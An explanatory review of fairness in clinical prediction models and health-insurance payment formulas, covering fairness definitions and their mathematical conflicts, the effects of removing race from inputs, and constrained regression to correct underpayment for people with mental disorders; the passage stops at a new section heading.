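# Fairness-aware machine learning in clinical and health-insurance prediction

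## Clinical risk scores, payment formulas and definitions of fairness

Hospitals and health insurers use statistical models to make predictions about individuals. A clinical risk score estimates the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition. A payment formula estimates what an insurer's member will cost in a given year, so that a public program can pay the insurer accordingly. Both kinds of model can err more for some groups than for others. Fairness-aware machine learning is the study of how to measure these differences and reduce them by changing the data, the training or the finished model. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or a diagnosis across which the model should be fair. Much of the theory comes from outside medicine, particularly from a dispute over scores that US courts use to predict reoffending, but the same mathematics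 applies to clinical and insurance models.

### How a risk score becomes a decision

UTICalc is a simple risk score that doctors use to decide whether a feverish child under two needs a urine test, which at that age usually means passing a catheter into the bladder. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 version, which has five yes-or-no inputs: whether the child is under 12 months old, is a girl or an uncircumcised boy, is Black, has a fever above 39°C, and has no other source of fever. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of a urinary tract infection. If the probability is 2% or more, the tool recommends the catheter. At that threshold, it catches about 95% of infections but also recommends a catheter for roughly two thirds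 of uninfected children.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average error on past patients' records. For each patient, X is the inputs, Y is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and f(X) is the predicted risk. The usual measure of error for one patient is −log f(X) if the event happened and −log(1 − f(X)) if it did not, so a confident mistake adds far more to the average than a hesitant one.

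Larger models draw on the whole electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, built such a score at Stanford. For each patient, they picked a random past visit as the moment of prediction. They turned everything in the record before that visit into yes-or-no inputs, each showing whether a particular diagnosis, drug or test had ever appeared. A patient counted as a case if a code for a heart attack, a stroke or fatal coronary disease appeared afterwards. The resulting table had 250,509 patients and 200,407 inputs. The researchers fitted the model on 80% of the patients and split the rest between choosing its settings and testing it. One weakness of this method is that a patient whose heart attack was treated at another hospital may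 appear healthy in the Stanford record.

To turn a predicted probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold T. The prediction Ŷ is 1 (a flag) when f(X) ≥ T and 0 otherwise. US guidelines set T at 7.5% for prescribing statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs. The choice of T reflects how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary intervention. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used 5% in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, because missing a recurrence does much more harm than an extra test. About three quarters of their patients had a predicted risk above that threshold.

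### Payment formulas

Risk adjustment means setting payments to health insurers by a formula that predicts each member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. The largest American example is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise be in traditional Medicare, the public program. MedPAC (2014), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that the formula combines a member's demographic data for the payment year with diagnoses from the year before. Analysts fit the formula by regression on the spending of people in traditional Medicare. This gives each diagnosis group a dollar amount, and a member's predicted cost is essentially the sum of the amounts that apply.

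A payment formula predicts a sum of money and has no threshold for flagging members, so every dollar of error affects what the insurer is paid. The relevant measure for a group is its net compensation, which is its mean predicted spending minus its mean observed spending. If people with some illness cost 12,000 dollars a year on average and the formula predicts 10,000, their net compensation is −2,000 dollars, and an insurer has a reason to avoid enrolling them.

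Small changes to such a formula shift large sums of money. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps the 2024 version of the formula for 2027 in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). According to ASHE, the American Society for Health Care Engineering, that version was fitted to diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, and CMS had proposed to refit it on data from 2023 and 2024. KFF, a health-policy research organization, estimates in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026) that total payments will rise by roughly 26 billion dollars in 2027. The final increase per member was about double the one first proposed, and KFF attributes the higher rates largely to the delay in changing the formula.

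### Measures of accuracy

AUROC, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though every patient's predicted risk would then be wrong. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, for example, the AUROC was 0.73 for men and 0.74 for women, yet the model overestimated men's risk and underestimated women's.

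The Brier score is the average of (f(X) − Y)², so lower is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% adds 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Unlike the AUROC, it penalizes wrong probabilities, but it is hard to interpret for rare events. In the Stanford data, 1.35% of patients had a cardiovascular event, so a model that gives everyone a risk of 1.35% has a Brier score of about 0.013, which looks excellent even though the model can't help a doctor tell which patients are at higher risk.

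For payment formulas the standard measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in spending that the formula accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean)²

An R-squared of 0 means the formula does no better than predicting average spending for everyone. Because R-squared adds up errors over the whole population, a formula can score well while underpaying for a small group year after year. In addition to R-squared, CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) therefore tabulates the ratio of predicted to actual spending for many subgroups, including people with diabetes and people with mental health conditions.

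### Three definitions of fairness

Let A be the protected attribute, and let a and b be two of its groups. The definitions below follow the notation of *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020).

**Demographic parity** requires that predictions be distributed alike in every group, whatever the true outcomes. With a threshold, this means that the same share of each group gets a flag:

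P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Age shows why few people want demographic parity for a diagnosis. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 40 to 55 had a cardiovascular event, against 4.0% of those aged 75 and over. Demographic parity by age would require doctors to offer statins to equal shares of both groups. Pfohl and colleagues consider the criterion of limited use in clinical prediction because it can prevent a model from using medically relevant facts and so make it worse for everyone.

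**Equalized odds** requires that false positive and false negative rates be the same in every group. The comparison is now among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The colorectal cancer model of Khor and colleagues, in the version without race as an input, missed 3.1% of White patients whose cancer returned and 12.0% of Hispanic patients whose cancer returned. The false positive rates were almost equal, at 69.1% and 70.0%, so the model fails equalized odds only because of the missed cases. The numbers of recurrences are small, and the confidence intervals for the two miss rates (0.8–6.2% and 6.0–18.6%) just overlap. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, requires only that the model catch the same share of people who have the event in each group. A stricter form of equalized odds drops the threshold and requires the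 whole distribution of predicted risks to match across groups, both among the ill and among the healthy. A model that meets it has equal error rates wherever a doctor later puts the threshold.

**Calibration within groups** requires that predicted risk agree with observed frequency in each group separately. Of the patients in any group with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% should have the event:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, A = a) = p, for every risk p and every group a

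*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites a diabetes score, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, that overestimated risk for White Americans and underestimated it for Black Americans. A predicted risk of 20% would therefore suggest a true risk below 20% for a White patient and above 20% for a Black patient. Good calibration overall does not guarantee good calibration within each group. The colorectal cancer model without race was almost perfectly calibrated across all patients, but among Black patients it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Its AUROC was nevertheless higher for Black patients than for any other group.

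### Why the definitions conflict

Each definition sounds reasonable, and it is natural to ask for all of them. When one group is sicker than another, that is impossible.

Suppose a score classifies patients in two groups of 1,000 each. The first group has 200 ill patients and the second has 100. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the ill patients, and half of the patients it flags are ill.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
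|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Healthy | 800 | 900 |
| Healthy and flagged | 120 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 120/800 = 15% | 60/900 = 6.7% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the score misses the same share of the ill. Yet a healthy member of group 1 runs more than twice the risk of a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

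FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate can be calculated from the share of a group that has the condition (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR). The number of correct flags is p(1 − FNR) times the size of the group. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false flags. Dividing the false flags by the number of healthy people, which is (1 − p) times the size of the group, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false positive rates must differ.

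Equalizing the two groups' false-positive rates means giving up either equal sensitivity or an equal share of correct flags. If group 1's rate is lowered to 6.7% while half of its flags stay correct, the score can raise only 53 false alarms and 53 correct flags, so it misses 147 ill people instead of 80. If group 2's rate is raised to 15% at the same sensitivity, the score raises 135 false alarms alongside 60 correct flags, so fewer than a third of that group's flags are correct.

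Chouldechova's formula concerns the share of flags that are correct at one threshold, which is close to calibration but not the same. Even if a score is calibrated, this share can differ between groups. With a threshold of 10%, most flagged patients in one group might have risks near 12%, and most in another near 40%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied calibration itself, with medical testing among their motivating examples. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same rate of illness or the score predicts perfectly.

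A few lines of algebra show why. In a calibrated group the average score equals p, the share who are ill. That average is also a mixture of the average score of the ill, m₁, and of the healthy, m₀:

p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and therefore p(1 − m₁ + m₀) = m₀

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, this equation allows only one value of p, so both groups must have the same rate of illness. The exception is when the bracket equals zero, which requires perfect prediction (m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1). The argument applies whether the scores come from a doctor or a neural network. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal rates of illness or nearly perfect prediction.

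So a developer has to choose between definitions of fairness, and there is no mathematical ranking of them. Chouldechova was writing about courts, where a high score can lead to a harsher penalty and false positives are the most important harm. In medicine, a high score may lead to a benefit, such as a preventive drug, or a burden, such as a catheter. Patients whom the score misses are likely to have the stronger complaint when it is used to offer the drug, but when it is used to decide on catheters, false positives put healthy children through an unnecessary procedure.

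### Deleting race or sex from the inputs

Some institutions have removed race from their clinical algorithms to prevent racial discrimination. The algorithms can still discriminate by race because their other inputs carry much of the same information.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested how well models could predict a patient's race from nursing notes after every explicit mention of race was deleted. They used notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients from one hospital in Boston and one in New York. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, while 42 physicians could not identify race from the same kind of redacted notes. Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anemia and asthma. Others had more to do with how nurses write. Mentions of bruising and redness pointed to White patients, and adding a remark that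 a family was "loving and caring" could flip one model's guess from Black to White. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced biased treatment decisions, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

Deleting an attribute can also do harm. If a group has a higher risk for reasons the remaining inputs do not capture, a model without the attribute will underestimate that risk. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* reports that removing race and ethnicity from a screening model worsened its calibration and substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening. In the colorectal cancer study, restoring race reduced missed recurrences among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 9.2% but raised them among White patients from 3.1% to 7.9%. The largest gap in false positive rates between groups also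 grew, from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Neither version was better for every group on net benefit, which weighs correct treatment against unnecessary treatment.

By contrast, the 2022 version of UTICalc dropped race and added the child's history of urinary infections and the duration of the fever. Anderson and colleagues found that the new version detected more similar shares of infections in Black and non-Black children. Of 112 Black children, 27 would have a catheter only under the new version and 7 only under the old one. But the researchers found no significant change in how well they estimated the children would fare, either overall or in the gap between the groups, after accounting for the burdens of tests, treatment and untreated infection. The comparison shows that a fairness measure can improve without much change in estimated patient outcomes, but it cannot isolate the effect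 of removing race because the revision changed three inputs at once.

Whether to include an attribute such as race depends a good deal on what the model predicts. Cancer recurrence is a biological event, even if records capture it imperfectly, whereas hospital admission is a decision someone makes. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) studied 376,211 emergency visits in Boston. Of visits by White patients, 43% ended in admission, compared with 29% for Black patients and 25% for Hispanic patients. Adding race to the model left the AUROC practically unchanged (0.838 and 0.839), but it lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. This brought the predictions closer to past practice, but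 admission records alone cannot establish whether that practice followed medical need.

Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. It arises, for example, when low spending reflects poor access to care rather than good health, as Obermeyer and colleagues found in an algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. Equalized odds and calibration cannot reveal it because both compare predictions with the same faulty records, so a model can satisfy either one perfectly and still be wrong about who is ill.

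### Where developers can intervene

Developers can act before, during or after training. Before training they can change the data, for instance by giving patients from small groups more weight or by sampling them more often. During training they can change what the computer optimizes. A fairness penalty adds a term to the objective:

minimize (average prediction error) + λR

Here R grows as the model violates a chosen fairness criterion, and the weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will trade for a smaller violation. A constraint puts a fixed limit on the violation. Adversarial training uses a second model to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output, and trains the predictor to make that prediction fail. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs or thresholds, for example by recalibrating each group's scores separately. It often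 takes the least work because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Ten studies changed the data, nine intervened during training and eight intervened after training. Many intervened before any of these stages, in the choice of outcome or inputs. The research teams reported success in 86% of the studies, but each team used its own standard, and the reviewers suspect that failures go unpublished. No team had tested its correction in a working clinic. None used a counterfactual measure of fairness, which uses a causal model to estimate how a prediction would change if the patient's protected attribute were different.

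The next eight cases focus on changes to training and on counterfactual methods, on which that review found relatively little. Two cases cover regression formulas for paying insurers, two cover adversarial training, and two cover definitions of fairness that depend on what would have happened to a patient in other circumstances. The last two measure how much fairness corrections reduce accuracy and benefit to patients. The cases were chosen for variety of method and for enough detail to follow step by step. They are not a representative sample, so the number of successes among them is little evidence of how often such corrections work.

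## Constrained regression for insurer payments: mental illness

In markets that use payment formulas, an insurer usually has to accept everyone who applies and may not charge sick people a higher premium. It can't turn away members of an underpaid group, but it can avoid the expected loss by designing a plan they won't choose. *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) gives mental illness as one example. If the formula pays for some mental conditions and not others, an insurer might leave the best mental health providers out of its network. This breaks no rule, and people who need those providers enroll elsewhere.

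There is some evidence that insurers act on this incentive. *Fair regression for health care spending* (Zink and Rose, 2020) cites several studies in which US insurers changed the drugs, services and providers they covered in ways that made their plans less attractive to groups for whom they were underpaid. In the Netherlands, several insurers have stated publicly that underpayment discourages them from improving care for the affected groups. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* reports that its authors had never seen an insurer in such a market advertise that it had contracted the best specialists for a chronic disease or a mental health problem.

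The usual remedy is to add an input for the underpaid group. Ordinary regression minimizes squared error, so payments for that group are then correct on average. If the average error among people with schizophrenia were not zero, changing the dollar amount for schizophrenia would reduce the squared error further. But some inputs are unavailable, and others give insurers an incentive to provide more of a service or record more of a diagnosis. Constrained regression keeps the same inputs and changes their dollar amounts.

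### The size of the shortfall

Zink and Rose drew a random sample of 100,000 people aged 21 to 63 from MarketScan, a database of insurance claims from large employers and private health plans. They used each person's age, sex and diagnoses in 2015 to predict total spending in 2016. They coded the diagnoses as yes-or-no variables for 62 of the 79 condition categories in the Medicare Advantage formula, dropping categories with fewer than 30 people. Average spending was $6,651, but the median was $1,511 because a small number of people cost a great deal.

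The protected attribute was a diagnosis of a mental health or substance use disorder. In the sample, 13.8% of people had one under a classification that covers every such diagnosis code. The formula's categories would have identified only 2.6%, because they cover just drug and alcohol psychosis, drug and alcohol dependence, schizophrenia, and a category for major depressive, bipolar and paranoid disorders. The formula therefore had no mental health input for about four in five people with a disorder.

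People with a disorder cost 11,520 dollars on average, and everyone else cost 5,880. Ordinary regression predicted 9,648 dollars for the people with a disorder, so their net compensation was −1,872 dollars. The predictive ratio expresses the same gap as a proportion, by dividing predicted by observed spending:

9,648 / 11,520 = 0.84

The formula overpaid by 293 dollars for everyone else. The mean residual difference, which is the difference between the two groups' net compensation, was −2,165 dollars. An insurer that replaced a member who had a disorder with one who did not would have gained 2,165 dollars in a year, on average.

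Zink and Rose also propose a measure of their own, the covariance between group membership and the formula's error. Let A be 1 for people with a disorder and 0 for everyone else, Y observed spending and Ŷ predicted spending. Then

Cov(A, Y − Ŷ) = mean of A(Y − Ŷ) − (mean of A) × (mean of Y − Ŷ)

If total predicted spending equals total observed spending, the mean error is zero and the last term disappears. The covariance is then the group's share of the population times its mean shortfall, 0.138 × 1,872, or about 258, compared with the reported value of 256. When the totals match, forcing the covariance to zero also forces the group's net compensation to zero.

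All these measures concern errors. Zink and Rose rejected demographic parity because people with a disorder really do cost about twice as much.

### Five ways to change the regression

Ordinary regression picks the dollar amounts that minimize Σ(Y − Ŷ)², the sum of squared errors over all members. Let S be the mean shortfall for people with a disorder, the negative of their net compensation. Zink and Rose compared five modifications of ordinary regression.

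The average constraint, which van Kleef and colleagues introduced, allows no shortfall on the data used for fitting:

minimize Σ(Y − Ŷ)² subject to S = 0

The weighted average constraint, from the same researchers, leaves a chosen fraction α of the shortfall that ordinary regression produces:

minimize Σ(Y − Ŷ)² subject to S = α × S(ordinary)

With α = 0 it is the average constraint, and with α = 1 it is ordinary regression.

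The covariance constraint is new, though it adapts earlier work on yes-or-no predictions. It sets an upper limit c, equal to a fraction m of the covariance under ordinary regression:

minimize Σ(Y − Ŷ)² subject to Cov(A, Y − Ŷ) < c

The other two methods use fairness penalties. One, which Calders and colleagues proposed in 2013, penalizes the squared difference D between the mean shortfall of people with a disorder and that of everyone else:

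minimize Σ(Y − Ŷ)² + λD²

The net compensation penalty, also new, uses the group's mean shortfall without squaring it:

minimize Σ(Y − Ŷ)² + λS

The researchers fitted each version on four fifths of the sample and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. The table shows each method's fairest result among the settings they tried.

| Method | R-squared | Predictive ratio, disorder | Net compensation, disorder | Net compensation, everyone else |
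|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | 0.837 | −$1,872 | $293 |
| Residual difference penalty (λ = 30,000) | 12.8% | 0.895 | −$1,208 | $188 |
| Weighted average constraint (α = 0.2) | 12.6% | 0.964 | −$411 | $62 |
| Net compensation penalty (λ = 10,000) | 12.5% | 0.980 | −$232 | $34 |
| Covariance constraint | 12.4% | 0.996 | −$46 | $4 |
| Average constraint | 12.4% | 0.996 | −$46 | $4 |

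The two strictest constraints removed 98% of the shortfall and lowered R-squared by half a percentage point. A shortfall of 46 dollars remained because a constraint that holds exactly on the data used for fitting holds only roughly on new people.

The loss of R-squared grows with the square of the correction. The average constraint corrects 1,826 dollars of the shortfall and lowers R-squared by 0.5 points. The weighted constraint corrects 80% as much, so its loss should be 64% as large (0.8²), or about 0.3 points, which matches the result. Both penalties fit the same curve. Choosing among the five methods therefore mostly meant choosing how much of the shortfall to correct, and the last part of the correction reduced R-squared the most.

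The covariance constraint performed the same for every m from 0.2 to 0.8, although m = 0.8 should have left most of the shortfall. The constraint as printed probably explains this. It limits a sum over all members, but the limit c is a covariance, which is an average. With 80,000 people in each fit, a limit of about 200 on the sum leaves a covariance of less than 0.003, effectively zero. If the researchers ran the constraint in that form, every setting of m required a full correction.

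The small loss of R-squared is weaker evidence than it appears. In *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research*, van de Ven and van Kleef (2024) argue that R-squared is a poor guide to insurers' incentives because it mixes costs that insurers can predict with accidents and sudden illnesses that they can't. They cite a Dutch formula in which adding socioeconomic inputs eliminated insurers' average gains and losses on socioeconomic groups but raised R-squared only from 0.3438 to 0.3440. A harmful change could also leave R-squared almost unchanged, so judging a constraint requires checking which other groups' payments it alters.

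### Why a large penalty overshoots

The net compensation penalty worked well at λ = 10,000 but badly at higher values. At 20,000 and 30,000 the formula heavily overpaid for people with a disorder, and at 30,000 R-squared fell to 9%. This happened because S isn't squared. Once the shortfall is gone, S becomes negative, and every further dollar of overpayment lowers the penalty term λS.

A little algebra shows how far it goes. Moving the shortfall from its ordinary value S₀ to some other value S adds K(S₀ − S)² to the squared error, where K is a positive constant that depends on the data. The regression now minimizes

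K(S₀ − S)² + λS, which gives S = S₀ − λ/(2K)

The shortfall decreases linearly as λ grows and can pass zero, becoming an overpayment. In the MarketScan data, λ = 10,000 reduced the shortfall by $1,640. If the same line continued, the overpayment would be about $1,400 per person at λ = 20,000 and about $3,000 at λ = 30,000.

With a squared penalty the regression minimizes

K(S₀ − S)² + λS², which gives S = S₀ × K/(K + λ)

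This shrinks toward zero as λ grows but never passes it. The same reasoning applies to D, with a different K.

Simulations in the preprint *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending (2019)* show that raising λ can push the protected group's net compensation past zero with the unsquared penalty, but brings it closer to zero with the squared penalty. In one artificial population, with samples of 1,000, ordinary regression gave the group a net compensation of −298. With λ set to 100, 1,000 and 5,000, the unsquared penalty changed this to −227, 408 and 3,231, and the squared penalty changed it to −215, −70 and −28. The squared penalty therefore probably performed poorly in the MarketScan table because λ was too small for 100,000 people.

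Zink and Rose suggest setting λ to a tenth of the sample size for the unsquared penalty. Stating the same goal as a limit, S ≤ z, is safer because raising payments further brings no benefit once the formula meets the limit. They also tested this version in the simulations.

### Which diagnoses carry the extra money

The payment formula has no input for having a mental disorder, so a constraint on people with mental disorders has to raise the amounts for inputs that are common in the group and lower others. In a sample of 100,000, the shortfall is $1,872 for each of 13,800 people, or about $26 million in total. If all of it had to pass through the 2,600 people in the formula's own mental health categories, insurers would receive nearly $10,000 more for each of them. In practice, some of the money can come through the amounts for age, sex and other illnesses, but the increases were still large.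 The amount for schizophrenia rose by 180%, the largest relative change, while the relative decreases elsewhere were much smaller.

Payments can therefore be right on average for the whole group but wrong for parts of it. Ordinary regression already paid the right amount on average for people in the schizophrenia category, so nearly tripling that amount almost certainly overpays for them. People whose only diagnosis is an anxiety disorder have no category, and their insurers receive roughly the same payment as before. An insurer that can tell the two groups apart, for example by which clinics it contracts, could welcome people with schizophrenia and still have a reason to avoid those with only an anxiety disorder. Zink and Rose do not report net compensation for parts of the group, so the size of this problem is unknown.

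Paying insurers almost three times as much for a schizophrenia code also gives them more reason to search records for the diagnosis and to encourage doctors to enter it. That effort might find people who need treatment, but it might also attach a serious label to doubtful cases. Van Kleef and colleagues cite research that found substantial "upcoding", the recording of more or graver diagnoses to raise payments, among Medicare's private plans. The MarketScan analysis holds coding behavior fixed, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain if insurers changed how they code.

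In the original Dutch study, Van Kleef and colleagues measured how a constraint affects groups already in the formula. They had data on 16.5 million people, nearly the whole population of the Netherlands, and a formula with 138 yes-or-no inputs. The formula underpaid insurers by 1,231 euros a year for people who had used home care in the previous year and by 922 euros for users of physiotherapy. The government had considered adding these services as inputs, but the health minister acknowledged that doing so would reward overuse.

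Eliminating the shortfall for home care users lowered R-squared from 22.5% to 22.2%. It also caused new errors. Insurers were now overpaid by up to 1,280 euros for people in the formula's 15 diagnosis groups, where the average error had been zero, and underpaid by up to 40 euros for the 91% of people in none of those groups. To weigh these effects against each other, the researchers split the population into 64 groups by home care, physiotherapy and diagnosis, and calculated

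L = Σ (group's share of the population) × |group's mean payment − mean cost|^p

A lower L means weaker incentives for insurers to select members, and p sets how heavily large errors count relative to small ones. With p = 2, L was lowest when the constraint removed 80% of the home care shortfall rather than all of it. With p = 1, L was also lowest with a partial correction.

This Dutch result is directly relevant to the MarketScan table, where a full correction looks best. Zink and Rose measured errors only for people with and without a mental disorder, so the table can't show whether a correction creates new errors for people with schizophrenia, diabetes or any other condition in the formula. If those errors were included, a partial correction, such as the weighted constraint with α = 0.2, might perform better than a full one.

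Some side effects were good, however. Van Kleef and colleagues linked their data to a health survey of 14,310 people. The 19% who rated their health as moderate or worse had a shortfall of 331 euros under the ordinary formula. The home care constraint reduced it to 118 euros, and the physiotherapy constraint to 8 euros. Either constraint helped all eight underpaid groups that the researchers identified in the survey, apparently because sick people share many of the same inputs.

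### When the inputs are poor stand-ins for the group

A constraint works well only if some inputs distinguish the group from everyone else. Zink and Rose simulated what can happen otherwise, using an artificial population of 100,000 in which 6% belonged to the protected group. People with two particular characteristics had a 51% chance of belonging to the group, and everyone else had a 1% chance. The regressions included the two characteristics separately or left one out, but had no input for the combination, so extra money for the group also went to many people outside it.

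In samples of 10,000, the average and covariance constraints brought the group's predictive ratio to 1.00 in all three scenarios. R-squared fell from 11.3% to −8.4% in the first scenario, from 56.6% to −31.2% in the second, and from 44.1% to −638% in the third. A negative R-squared means the predictions were worse than predicting the average for everyone.

The MarketScan result was much better than the simulated ones, which may be partly because it needed a smaller correction. The simulated formulas underpredicted the group's average by 30 to 45%, compared with 16% for mental disorders in MarketScan. Real spending also varies so much between individuals that moving money between groups adds little to the total squared error, so a small loss of R-squared in such data does not show that the money reached the right people.

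Zink and Rose conclude that the net compensation penalty balanced fairness and fit well in both the real and the simulated data. The simulation results seem less favorable. In the first scenario, with λ = 1,000, the penalty kept R-squared at 10.2% but raised the predictive ratio only from 0.55 to 0.65. It reduced fit less than a full constraint did because it corrected much less of the underpayment. A weighted average constraint with α = 0.8 gave almost the same result, with an R-squared of 10.5% and a predictive ratio of 0.64.

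### Several groups at once, with reinsurance

A regulator has to set payments for many illnesses. In *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*, McGuire, Zink and Rose (2020) applied constraints for four groups at once: people with cancer, diabetes, heart disease and mental illness. They used 2017 claims for 5 million people in MarketScan and started from the formula for the Marketplaces, where Americans buy individual insurance under the Affordable Care Act. That formula, unlike Medicare's, uses diagnoses from the same year as the spending it predicts, which makes R-squared much higher.

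The researchers removed the inputs based on prescriptions, because paying insurers more when a patient fills a prescription encourages overprescribing. They set aside 1% of all funds for reinsurance, which reimbursed 80% of a member's costs above a high threshold. They also required payments to match spending in each of the four groups. The ratio of total payments to total costs rose from 0.81 to 1.01 for mental illness and from 0.83 to 1.02 for heart disease.

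The constraints also brought payments closer to the correct level for 15 of the 17 other broad illness groups. The ratios for the other two, pregnancy complications and conditions around birth, each fell by 0.01. Few people in those two groups had any of the four constrained illnesses. Much of the money for these changes came from the 14.5% of people with no recorded illness in any group. The original formula overpaid for them by $2,258 on average, and the new one by $855.

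Payment system fit, an R-squared that counts reinsurance as part of the payment, rose from 36.8% to 52.7%, but the gain came from the reinsurance. Without the constraints, the same formula with reinsurance reached 55.7%, so the constraints lowered fit by three percentage points. Van de Ven and van Kleef also criticize this measure because reinsurance mostly covers costs that nobody could have predicted, and unpredictable costs give insurers little reason to avoid anyone. They compare two Dutch payment schemes. One, which reimburses half of everyone's costs and has no formula, has a fit of 75% but removes only half of the predictable gains and losses on the groups studied. The actual 2016 formula had a fit of about 30% but removed 84% of them. The ratios for each illness are therefore better evidence of what McGuire and colleagues achieved.

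Their results repeat two problems from the single-group study. First, the amounts for major depression, psychosis and personality disorders more than doubled, which strengthens the incentive to record them. Second, the constraints again needed good inputs. R-squared was 36.4% with all the condition categories, but fell to −25.6% with only the 18 that best predicted spending, none of them a mental illness. With the same 18 categories, penalties for the four groups kept R-squared at 32.1%, but the payment ratio for mental illness fell to 0.65, well below where it started. When the inputs are too poor to achieve both accuracy and adequate payment for the group, a penalty preserves accuracy by underpaying the group, which a constraint does not allow.

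Zink and Rose call balancing fairness across a growing number of groups an unsolved problem. In their simulations, correcting payments for one group generally neither helped nor harmed a second, partly overlapping group, though in the third scenario the second group went from nearly correct payment to an overpayment of 44. Someone also has to decide which groups get a constraint, and those with well-funded advocacy organizations may get one while others remain underpaid unnoticed. The choice is also limited by the data, since payment systems have no individual records of poverty or housing.

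Surveys can fill some of these gaps. The average constraint requires only a group's mean spending and how common each of the formula's inputs is among its members, and a good sample can supply both. In *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*, Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020) used a survey of 380,000 people to set constraints for a Dutch formula that covers 17 million. The next section examines the more recent *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, which handles several racial and ethnic groups at once, with spending targets that can exceed those groups' current spending.

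Computing time need not be an obstacle. Zink and Rose's general-purpose software took seven hours for 100,000 people and three days for a million, but van Kleef and colleagues fitted a regression with the average constraint to data on 16.5 million people, using a standard option in the statistics program SAS.

### Constrained regression in the Dutch payment system

The Netherlands has used constrained regression in its national formula since 2024. The 2023 formula still overpaid for healthy people and underpaid for the chronically ill, according to the follow-up study *Vervolgonderzoek constrained regression (2025)*. In *ex ante vormgeving risicovereveningsmodel 2024*, a letter to parliament, the Dutch health ministry (2023) announced a constraint based on medicine use over several years. Tests showed that it would roughly halve the overpayment for people who choose a higher deductible, who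 tend to be healthy. The minister said the main drawback was that average errors for groups already in the formula would no longer be zero, but judged that the gains outweighed it. The change applies to the formula for physical health care, so it does not directly test the method for mental illness.

Van Kleef and van Vliet (2025), in *Evaluatie risicoverevening 2024 & 2025*, found that the new system compensates insurers almost fully for the difference in cost between people with and without a chronic condition. Large over- and underpayments remain for some specific conditions. Their evaluation covers the whole payment system, which changed in other ways too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

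As is typical of the field, it also measures payments and costs, not whether insurers contract with better clinics or patients get better care. *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization* notes that only a few studies have looked beyond incentives to insurers' actions and their effects, and that the most prominent of these rely on models of insurer behavior. The MarketScan results show that a regulator could remove most of an insurer's average loss on people with mental disorders, but whether insurers would respond by offering them better care remains untested.

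## Constrained regression for Medicare: race and ethnicity

The constraint for mental illness set payments equal to the observed cost of care for people with a disorder. That target makes sense only if spending reflects how much care people need. Some groups receive less care than equally ill people in other groups, and paying insurers the observed cost for these groups finances the same low level of care the following year. The best-known evidence that spending and need diverge by race comes from software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra help.

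### A care-management score trained on cost

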